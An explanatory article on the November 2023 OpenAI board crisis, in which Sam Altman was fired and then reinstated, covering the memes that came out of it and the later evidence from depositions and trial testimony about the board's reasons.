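# Memes of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman's firing

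## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why did it produce so many jokes?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reasons. Over the next five days OpenAI had two interim chief executives, nearly all of its staff threatened to leave, its biggest investor offered to hire them all, and Altman got his job back. Much of this happened on X, formerly Twitter, where onlookers responded to the lack of explanation with memes, which are phrases, images and joke formats that people copy and vary online. People still use some of those phrases, often as shorthand for an argument about whether OpenAI puts safety or profit first.

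### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. As a compromise, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could make at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit.

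The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI put the warning in large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

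Big technology companies usually leave more control with their founders. Meta and Google, for example, give theirs lasting control through special voting shares (Newsday, 2023). At OpenAI, a handful of directors had "complete, unchecked power to remove the CEO", according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

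None of this attracted much notice while OpenAI was a research laboratory of about 100 people, but after ChatGPT it was one of the most valuable startups in the world. In October 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) put the valuation under discussion at $86 billion. Outside investors would buy shares from existing holders in a tender offer, letting staff cash out without the company going public. The deal was in its final stages when the board acted and might have closed the following month, according to *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor), so employees were perhaps weeks away from a large payout.

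Meanwhile the board had shrunk to six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. The investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, had all left during 2023. The four who voted to dismiss Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman.

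According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company replaced that arrangement in October 2025 and is now a public benefit corporation whose shareholders own ordinary, uncapped stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and still appoints its directors.

### Five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman learned in a separate call soon afterwards that he had lost his board seat. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Brockman made this sequence public on X that night.

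OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The sentence was widely quoted. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and wrote that Brockman would stay on as president. Within hours, Brockman posted on X a message to staff that read "based on today's news, i quit." Three senior researchers also resigned. An OpenAI investor told Fortune (2023) that the board had not informed investors in advance.

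By Saturday investors were pushing for Altman's return and the board was talking to him. On Sunday he and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced Murati, who had sided with Altman. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. VentureBeat reported that just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. Microsoft then extended job offers to all 770 OpenAI employees. Since it already held an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, it stood to gain both the staff and the technology without buying the company.

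On Monday 20 November more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman the news three days earlier, signed it too. He posted on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it; Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, preserves the full text. The board had lost one of its four votes. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

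The deal came late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already Wednesday in New York, so accounts give both dates. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the news before 2 a.m. Eastern time. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept a seat. Shear posted that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after about 72 hours of work. Altman and Taylor made the return formal at the end of the month in messages that also announced a non-voting board observer for Microsoft, and Taylor promised an independent review. The employees got their share sale in February 2024, later than planned but at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion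 Valuation* (2024).

### Four words for two camps

Many of the jokes assumed that the reader knew the factions in an argument about AI that was already under way.

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members came to see advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and EA donors have funded much of the work on that risk. OpenAI had an early link to EA through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board in 2019.

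*e/acc*, short for effective accelerationism, is an online movement for building AI as fast as possible. The name parodies effective altruism. Supporters put "e/acc" after their names on X. They tend to argue that delay is the real danger because it postpones the benefits AI could bring.

*Doomer* is a mocking name for someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The usual example is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appeared in jokes about the firing although he had no post at OpenAI. The word has stayed in use, and Fortune (2025) covered *Doomers*, a stage play about the crisis.

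*Decel*, from "decelerate", is a mocking name for anyone who wants AI development slowed. It is broader than "doomer", since someone may want a slower pace because of jobs or disinformation without expecting extinction, but people on the e/acc side often use the two words interchangeably.

These labels fit the people involved rather loosely. Know Your Meme's later entry on Altman places him at the head of OpenAI's "accelerationists", though he had spoken publicly about the existential dangers of future AI. It puts Toner in a camp it describes as "degrowth", "doomer" or "ethicist", which are three different positions.

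### Why the crisis suited memes

The board's silence was the main reason for the jokes. "Not consistently candid" is a polite way to accuse someone of misleading people, and it could cover anything from a minor omission to fraud. OpenAI declined to answer questions about it. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing was not about "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". That ruled out nearly every usual reason for a board to fire someone, and the only reason Lightcap gave was a "breakdown in communication". A week after the firing, the directors had still not explained themselves. Even Nadella, whose company had the most money at risk, never received a clear explanation, according to Windows Central's report of his May 2026 testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI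 and Altman.

So people guessed who was behind the firing. Some users on X and Reddit decided it was D'Angelo. Others picked Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and a major funder of effective altruism, who replied that the news had surprised him too. Anyone could also joke about the firing, which took less evidence than accusing someone.

The participants also gave people material for jokes by conducting much of the crisis in public. Altman's farewell and Brockman's resignation were both posted on X in lower case. On Saturday night Altman wrote that he loved the OpenAI team, and Murati, whom the board had appointed to replace him a day earlier, replied with a blue heart. Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and had since fallen out with Altman, spent the weekend replying to memes, mostly with a laughing emoji, according to Fortune (2023). When the crisis was over, Brockman posted a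 group photograph of smiling staff, which Fortune (2023) reprinted, with the words "We are so back", already a stock phrase in internet jokes about reversals of fortune. Readers could see the original posts and add their own comments without waiting for press coverage.

The story also changed so quickly that almost any joke about how it would end had a chance of coming true. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) kept a running log of events and compared the plot to the television series *Succession*. On Saturday alone, readers could learn that Altman was pitching a new startup to investors, that OpenAI's backers were planning to threaten lawsuits, that the board had agreed in principle to resign but then wavered past a five o'clock deadline, and that OpenAI's management was "optimistic" about getting Altman back.

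The Daily Dot (2023) collected examples of the jokes with their dates. On Saturday one user posted a scene from the series *Entourage*, in which a rehired character storms back into his office with a paintball gun, as "footage" of Altman's return. On Sunday another posted the singer David Byrne rehearsing dance moves, captioned as Altman practising his entrance for Monday morning. By Monday morning Altman was on his way to Microsoft and the jokes seemed out of date, but by Wednesday he was returning to OpenAI and they looked like predictions. That day Mike Bird summed up the week with a version of the famous Soviet photographs from which censors removed Stalin's companions one by one, changed so that Stalin himself is the last to disappear.

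The reach of these jokes is easy to overstate, and the material that spread most widely came from the people involved. One early joke, an X post of 18 November about the general confusion, drew about 6,000 likes in three days, and a meme on Reddit drew a few hundred upvotes. Altman's farewell post drew 98,000 likes in three days.

### The visitor badge

The best example is a photograph that Altman posted on Sunday 19 November, while he was at headquarters for the talks. He is holding up a green guest badge on a lanyard with OpenAI's name on it. His caption was "first and last time i ever wear one of these".

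The picture is funny even to people who know nothing about AI, because it shows a founder who had to sign in as a guest at his own company. The caption could mean that Altman would never need a guest badge again because he was about to get his staff pass back, or because he was about to leave for good. He did not explain which he meant, and he may not have known on Sunday afternoon.

Within a day, news sites were reusing the photograph with different interpretations. In CNN's *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI … with a guest badge*, Goldman took it as a sign that Altman was at least considering a comeback. D'Cruze (2023), in *'First and last time I ever wear one of these'*, called the post "cryptic" and mentioned it alongside an executive's optimism about reinstatement. After the talks collapsed, NDTV's *First And Last Time* (2023) ran the same image on 20 November with the news that he would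 not return. India TV's headline called it his "last picture at OpenAI", although the article still described negotiations over his return. News sites changed the meaning of the same unaltered photograph by giving it new headlines based on the previous few hours' events.

For about two days, the picture seemed more likely to be a farewell, because Altman was apparently headed to Microsoft. After the agreement of 21–22 November, it became a joke about his comeback. By May 2024 the picture had about 20 million views and 99,000 likes, slightly more likes than his goodbye had received in its first three days.

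## Where did "What did Ilya see?" come from, and what had he seen?

"What did Ilya see?" is one of the longest-lived phrases of the crisis. It refers to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman. The earliest well-documented use dates from Thursday 23 November 2023, after Altman had got his job back. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had ridiculed "doomers", posted on X: "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" A few hours later Musk replied: "Yeah! Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" Mollman (2023) reported both posts that Saturday in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*.

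Andreessen's "Seriously though" sounds like someone returning to a joke, so other people were probably already asking the question. The examples in Know Your Meme's entry on the firing run to about 20 November and do not include it. That would fit the question having started in the middle of the week, though the entry is far from complete. In *What did Ilya see?*, a book chapter named after the phrase, Manning puts Musk's post first and says the question went viral soon afterwards. But Mollman, writing within two days of the exchange, described Musk as answering Andreessen, so it is more likely that Andreessen posted first.

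Anyone who asks "What did Ilya see?" assumes that Sutskever saw some particular thing, presumably an AI system, and that it frightened him into acting. The question leaves out a more ordinary possibility, that he had worked with Altman for years and stopped trusting him. Musk had encouraged the more dramatic reading since the weekend of the firing. When an X user suggested that there might be a "bombshell variable" unknown to the public, he replied "Exactly." He was not a neutral observer, since he now ran a competitor, xAI. People who found such fears silly could also ask the question with a straight face and leave others to decide whether they meant it.

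Sutskever's behaviour that week weakens the theory that he was trying to keep a dangerous machine out of Altman's hands. By Monday he regretted his part in the firing, and on Wednesday he greeted Altman's return by writing that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was.

### "Feel the AGI"

People found the theory believable partly because Sutskever was already concerned about AI's dangers. A month before the firing, he had told *MIT Technology Review* that his new focus was preventing an artificial superintelligence, an AI that outmatches humans, from going rogue. The day after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) brought up the interview.

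While the crisis was still going on, The Atlantic reported that Sutskever often urged colleagues to "feel the AGI", meaning roughly to take seriously how close and how important the technology was, and that he led staff in chanting the words at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. At a leadership retreat, he burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI at odds with human interests. The chant expressed at least as much enthusiasm as fear, and people still post it when a new model impresses them. In November 2023, though, it helped make Sutskever look like a prophet, which made it easier to believe he had seen something.

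In 2025 The Atlantic published an article adapted from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. It describes Sutskever telling researchers in the summer of 2023 that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI. The story came out too late to explain why people believed the theory in 2023, but it gave them a new reason to keep repeating the question.

*Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*, by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. According to Know Your Meme, Sutskever told a staff meeting that Friday that the decision was necessary to protect OpenAI's mission. In a memo the next day, Lightcap denied that safety practices were the reason, but he also wrote that management had played no part in the decision, so he was not well placed to know the directors'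 motives.

Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working for OpenAI at the time and talked to Sutskever nearly every week, wrote in *Updates!* that he knew only what was in the press. He added that anything Sutskever would tell him about it, he would also tell the world.

### Q*

About a day before Andreessen's post, Reuters reported on something Sutskever might have seen. Two anonymous sources said several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources connected the letter with an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. The sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances.

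According to one source, the new system could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing power. Chatbots in 2023 wrote by predicting the next word. Many different next words can work in an essay, but a mathematical problem has one right answer, and a single bad step usually makes the answer wrong. A program that could get such problems right might be starting to reason. The problems were easy, but the researchers were optimistic because they expected the method to improve.

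Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name. A popular guess was that it combined Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. The combination might let a model search through possible lines of reasoning and follow the promising ones. OpenAI did not confirm this.

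The story was easy to mock because a machine that might end humanity could apparently do a child's homework, and the letter Q lent itself to puns on QAnon, the American conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts signed "Q". People could also reuse an older joke. On 18 September 2023, an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples had posted that AGI "has been achieved internally". Altman repeated the line in a Reddit comment a week later, and *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* called it "the sentence of the week". DailyAI reported that some readers took Altman seriously, so he edited the comment to explain that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

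After the Q* report, the joke was easy to read as a confession, and so was a remark Altman had made at a summit in San Francisco the day before the board fired him. He said that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Reuters ended its Q* story with this remark and a line noting his dismissal a day later, which made it easy for readers to connect the two.

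The evidence for the connection was poor. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and the researchers who supposedly wrote the letter did not respond to requests for comment. In one version of the Reuters text, Murati told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In another, which includes OpenAI's response after publication, she only mentioned Q* and said that a letter had gone to the board. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Murati was telling staff what the media were about to report. If so, the apparent confirmation from a senior executive partly repeated the media's own story.

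Others disputed the story. According to The Decoder, a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that the letter therefore played no role in the firing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked people on X to ignore the "deluge of complete nonsense" about Q* and said nearly every leading laboratory was working on similar ideas. By early December, people were betting on the subject in a prediction market, and *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) summarized the bettors' view that Q* probably existed, was not a breakthrough, and had nothing to do with the firing.

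In hindsight, the traders look too sceptical about the breakthrough. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" that November, which came close to admitting that the project was real. In July 2024 press reports identified Q* as the earlier name of Strawberry, the project behind o1, which OpenAI released that September. o1 was the company's first "reasoning model", meaning that it works through a problem in many steps before answering. AI has since gone far beyond grade-school problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026.

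The rumour was about an important project, but that does not mean the project was the reason for the firing. OpenAI was selling the resulting technology to the public within a year, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery so alarming that the chief scientist had to remove the chief executive. Someone who believes the rumour could answer that Altman was back in charge by then. Settling the question requires evidence of what the directors thought in November 2023, most of which came out later.

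### What the directors were worried about

Toner gave the first detailed account from inside the board in a podcast interview at the end of May 2024. She said the directors had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", the line that made headlines (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

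The Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed new systems before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes a 2025 Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, that described Altman shortly before the firing as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency".

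These safety complaints are serious, because the directors could not supervise reviews if they had false information about them. But the complaints concern approvals and paperwork for GPT-4, which anyone could use by the time of the firing, so no one needed to have seen a frightening new system to make them. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, described a different safety dispute, over resources. He told Bloomberg in 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted to spend much more on safety and people like Altman did not, according to Fortune (2024).

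Other complaints had little to do with AI. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that OpenAI's investors would not share its profits. Altman said he did not benefit from it. Murati had told directors she doubted his leadership. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did.

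### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever explained his reasons only when Musk's lawsuit forced him to. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. They had asked him for supporting screenshots; he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

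The memo did touch on safety, but the accusation was again about honesty. In a section involving the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board.

The memo was also secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about the matter, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had also repeated a claim that Altman's previous employer, the startup incubator Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not check with Lightcap. Asked about this, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is therefore good evidence of why Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but weaker evidence that everything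 in it was true.

Sutskever gave much the same account at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". His doubts therefore went back to about the time of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so a result from the autumn of 2023, such as the one Altman had hinted at in San Francisco, cannot have started them.

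It might still have determined the timing, but Sutskever explained that differently. He said in his deposition that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The departures of Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis during 2023 had created that majority.

Toner's testimony at the same trial also suggests that no single shocking event led to the firing. According to Fortune (2026), she said that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. By the time the deposition became public, the blogger Zvi (2025) had concluded in *OpenAI* that the affair was primarily "a lying and management problem".

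Sutskever was still worried about dangerous AI. He testified that the way Altman behaved did not help OpenAI reach any ambitious goal, and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. The Atlantic reported that he had told three directors he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". His fear was about who would be in charge when AGI arrived, so it does not imply that he believed AGI already existed.

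*The New Yorker* returned to the documents in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew, they drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI and went on to run its rival Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Their article gives more weight to safety than Sutskever's testimony does, and describes OpenAI weakening or abandoning its safety commitments under commercial pressure, but it too is about how people ran the company.

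The magazine's dossier of about 70 pages is probably not identical to the 52-page memo in the court record, but the two very likely overlap, since they have the same author and contain the same accusation. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, which might account for the extra pages, but that is a guess.

The best answer is that Ilya Sutskever saw screenshots. The only support for a frightening discovery comes from two anonymous sources, who described a letter that Reuters never saw and called it one factor among several. Neither Sutskever nor Toner gave such a discovery as a reason for the firing under oath.

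### The question after 2023

The phrase was well established before most of this evidence appeared. In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman whether Sutskever was being held hostage in a secret nuclear facility, and then what Ilya had seen. Altman answered that neither Sutskever nor anyone else at OpenAI had seen AGI. He also said the company was not ready to talk about Q*, and speculation continued.

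On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but people on X still took his departure as a clue. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, resigned at the same time. The Daily Dot found one user asking Leike to publish his reasons in more detail and another asking "what did he see???" According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Sutskever later said in the deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision", which became his company Safe Superintelligence.

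In 2026 some users stopped asking what Sutskever had seen and posted that he had been right. They could cite his testimony to show that he was right to distrust Altman, but not that he had seen a secret machine. People, including Manning, now also use the question to ask whether insiders at AI companies know about dangers that the public does not. The rest of the book is about a reading list of nearly 30 papers and other works that Sutskever once recommended to the programmer John Carmack as covering "90% of what matters today".

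## Who posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and what did the posts achieve?

OpenAI employees wrote the best-known slogan of the crisis. Early on Monday 20 November 2023, many of them began posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. Two days earlier, on Saturday, they had made a similar effort with posts containing only hearts.

### The hearts

The hearts on Saturday evening were replies to Altman's post "i love the openai team so much", starting with a blue one from Murati. Business Insider's *Sam Altman kicked off a flood of ❤️ emoji posts* (2023) describes what followed. Brockman added a red heart, then reposted Murati's with a yellow one. Lightcap, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and dozens of others, from executives to technical staff, sent red hearts. The ChatGPT app's official account posted a white heart, but Sutskever did not post any hearts.

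Business Insider wondered whether the heart emojis were a coded pressure campaign, whether Altman had already agreed to come back, and whether the colours meant anything. Heath reports in *Why OpenAI employees were posting all those heart emojis* that, according to several sources, employees were showing the board who would leave to follow Altman to a new company. That fits the timing, since the board had just missed its deadline to avert a mass resignation, according to Fortune (2023).

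The colours of the hearts probably meant nothing, but people kept asking about them. When Altman (2023) officially announced his return at the end of November, he included more hearts, and someone replied, "What does the black heart mean?"

An employee who posted a heart could also say later that it meant only affection for colleagues or sympathy for Altman. The directors may have understood the message, but they still hired Shear on Sunday night.

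### Six identical words

The slogan appeared soon after Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. NDTV reported that Murati, Lightcap and Kwon posted exactly the same sentence, and that Altman answered most of his former colleagues with a heart. MSPoweruser also lists Peter Welinder, the vice president of product, a research scientist and a product designer, so people outside management posted it too. It is unclear who wrote the slogan.

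Abrams and Williams (2023), in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, called the posts a copy-and-paste version of "I'm Spartacus". In the 1960 film *Spartacus*, the Romans offer to spare a group of captured slaves if they identify their leader, and one man after another stands up and claims to be him. The comparison fits because it is hard to punish one person for saying what everyone else is saying.

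The sentence sounds like a compliment to the staff and does not mention Altman. It was also a warning to the directors, who had the legal power to run OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Microsoft's job offers made the warning much easier to believe.

Posting the same words also helped employees find out what their colleagues would do. An employee who resigned alone would lose a job and change nothing, but if one threatened to resign along with 700 colleagues, the board would probably give in before they had to leave. Each employee therefore needed to know how many others would go. Identical posts were easy to recognise and count, and each new one made joining a little safer for the next person.

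Sociologists call this a threshold model. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a company of 100 people:

- 5 will post whatever happens.
- 15 will post once they have seen 5 posts.
- 30 will post once they have seen 20.
- 50 will post once they have seen 50.

The first 5 bring in the next 15, which makes 20. Those 20 bring in 30 more, and the resulting 50 bring in everyone else. If the group of 15 is slightly more nervous and waits for 10 posts instead of 5, the campaign stops at 5 people, although opinion in the company has barely changed. But if 5 executives from the most cautious group post early anyway, the count reaches 10 and all 100 people join.

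Real employees do not have such exact thresholds, but the example shows why it mattered that people as senior as Murati, Lightcap and Kwon posted early. It also shows why near-unanimity is weak evidence of strong feeling, since everyone in the example posts but only five people would have done so alone.

### The letter

The posts did not commit anyone to leaving. The staff letter, which became public on the same Monday, came closer. In it, employees threatened to leave but kept the option to stay, writing that Microsoft had jobs for all of them "should we choose to join". They also wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", had given no specific examples to support their allegations against Altman, and had negotiated in bad faith.

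Reports give different numbers of signatures, mostly because employees kept signing while journalists were counting. An early Business Insider report gives nearly 500, and TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign* gives slightly more. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* gives over 700, then 95% of the 770 employees by Monday evening, which would be about 730. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) put the total at "at least 725". Another widely repeated figure is 745, or about 97% of the staff. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, written during the 2026 trial, gives more than 750. The total number of employees was also approximate, so the difference between the last two figures matters little. Either way, about 20 or 25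 people had not signed.

Altman knew about the letter before it reached the board. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked whether it was time to send the letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi".

The directors seem to have misjudged the staff, hundreds of whom apparently felt strongly about the firing by Monday. A newspaper had reported that Sutskever expected employees to cheer when Altman was fired. Asked about this in his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

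Sutskever's signature may have been the most important. Early that morning, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. Scott asked, "For real this time?" She replied that it seemed so, because "Ilya signed our petition". In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and said he did not think destroying the company would have served its mission.

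A deal took almost two more days, and investors and Microsoft were also pressing the board, so the posts alone don't explain Altman's return. Their clearest effect was probably on other employees, who could see from the hearts and the slogan that a mass resignation was possible before anyone had to sign a threat to resign.

### Why did they do it?

Because everyone used the same words, the posts reveal very little about anyone's reasons.

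Loyalty is the simplest explanation for the posts, and some of it was certainly real. Employee Will Depue wrote on Saturday that he was "really crushed" to see Altman and Brockman go. One of Heath's sources said that a very large portion of the staff were at OpenAI because of the two men. But employees were also trusting Altman over the directors, and Quartz pointed out that they were supporting him even if they did not know exactly why the board had fired him.

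Someone could also sign the letter without much loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed it, though she testified for Musk's side in May 2026 that the company had become more focused on products and less on research. According to a court report on Sarkari Forms, she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought his return was the best way for OpenAI to "not disintegrate". The Mendocino Voice (2026) adds that she later worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those whose resignation the letter had demanded.

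Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. On Tuesday Abrams and Williams's newsletter described the planned share sale as "essentially dead". Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was publicly offering to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who moved there. For researchers, then, the bigger risk was to the stock they already owned. Resigning would have made that stock worth much less, so threatening to resign protected their money only if the board gave in before they had to do it.

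Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded that a vast majority of employees preferred working at a more traditional startup to the slow, cautious development the board could have chosen. That is plausible, but it is an inference from what employees did, since few people would say on X that they were defending a payout. Sutskever, one of the few signers asked under oath about a financial motive, said he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. His lawyer stopped him from saying how much it was worth. Sutskever was a co-founder who had just voted to fire Altman, so his answer is a poor guide to what the other signers were thinking.

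*Pressure* probably mattered more as the number of signatures grew, since refusing to sign would not have stood out at first. In her May 2024 interview, Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was on the losing side and was not an employee, so this is a secondhand claim from an interested party. But employees did have an incentive to sign, because by Monday Altman looked likely to be their boss again, either at OpenAI or at Microsoft, and nobody would want to be one of the 25 people who had not asked for him back.

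Murati's behaviour shows how little a public post can reveal. She posted a heart and the slogan, and hers was the first name on the letter. Yet she was the main source of Sutskever's screenshots, and Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the firing. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said in her deposition that she stood by her criticisms of Altman, but that they were entirely about management. She may have thought he managed badly but still wanted him back once the company seemed about to collapse.

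Finally, Altman had professional help. Farrow and Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in 2026 that he spent the weekend at his San Francisco house planning his return. His advisers included Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, who encouraged him to be active on social media, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who sent a journalist negative information about the board. According to McCauley's testimony in *The Mendocino Voice*, the directors also heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup".

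There was a campaign, and the post that prompted the hearts is one a communications adviser would recommend. But there is no good evidence that Lehane or Chesky wrote the slogan or told employees to post it. Employees had their own reasons to be angry with the board, so the advisers probably helped direct anger that already existed.

### How the slogan aged

OpenAI's official account posted the sentence on 22 November, the day Altman's return became public. Employees had earlier posted it as a warning to the people in charge of OpenAI.

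The slogan became awkward ten months later, when Murati announced on 25 September 2024 that she was leaving. The chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, announced their departures within hours. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that the slogan, which Murati had once shared, "now appears to be aging poorly". Sutskever had already left, and only three of the eleven original co-founders remained, one of them on leave.

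People on X made other jokes about the same departures. Gray reports in *The OpenAI talent exodus has become the joke of the moment* that a venture capitalist joked that OpenAI had no senior executives left. Others reposted a 2023 *Wired* cover showing Altman, Brockman, Murati and Sutskever, because two of the four had since left and Brockman was on leave.

The trial in May 2026 produced a new meme from the same weekend. While employees were posting hearts and slogans, Altman privately texted Murati to ask whether her talks with the board were going "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Fortune reported that the exchange had inspired many memes. Altman then asked who the new chief executive was, and Murati described Shear as "rando twitch guy".

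## How did the jokes turn the crisis into a story of safety against profit?

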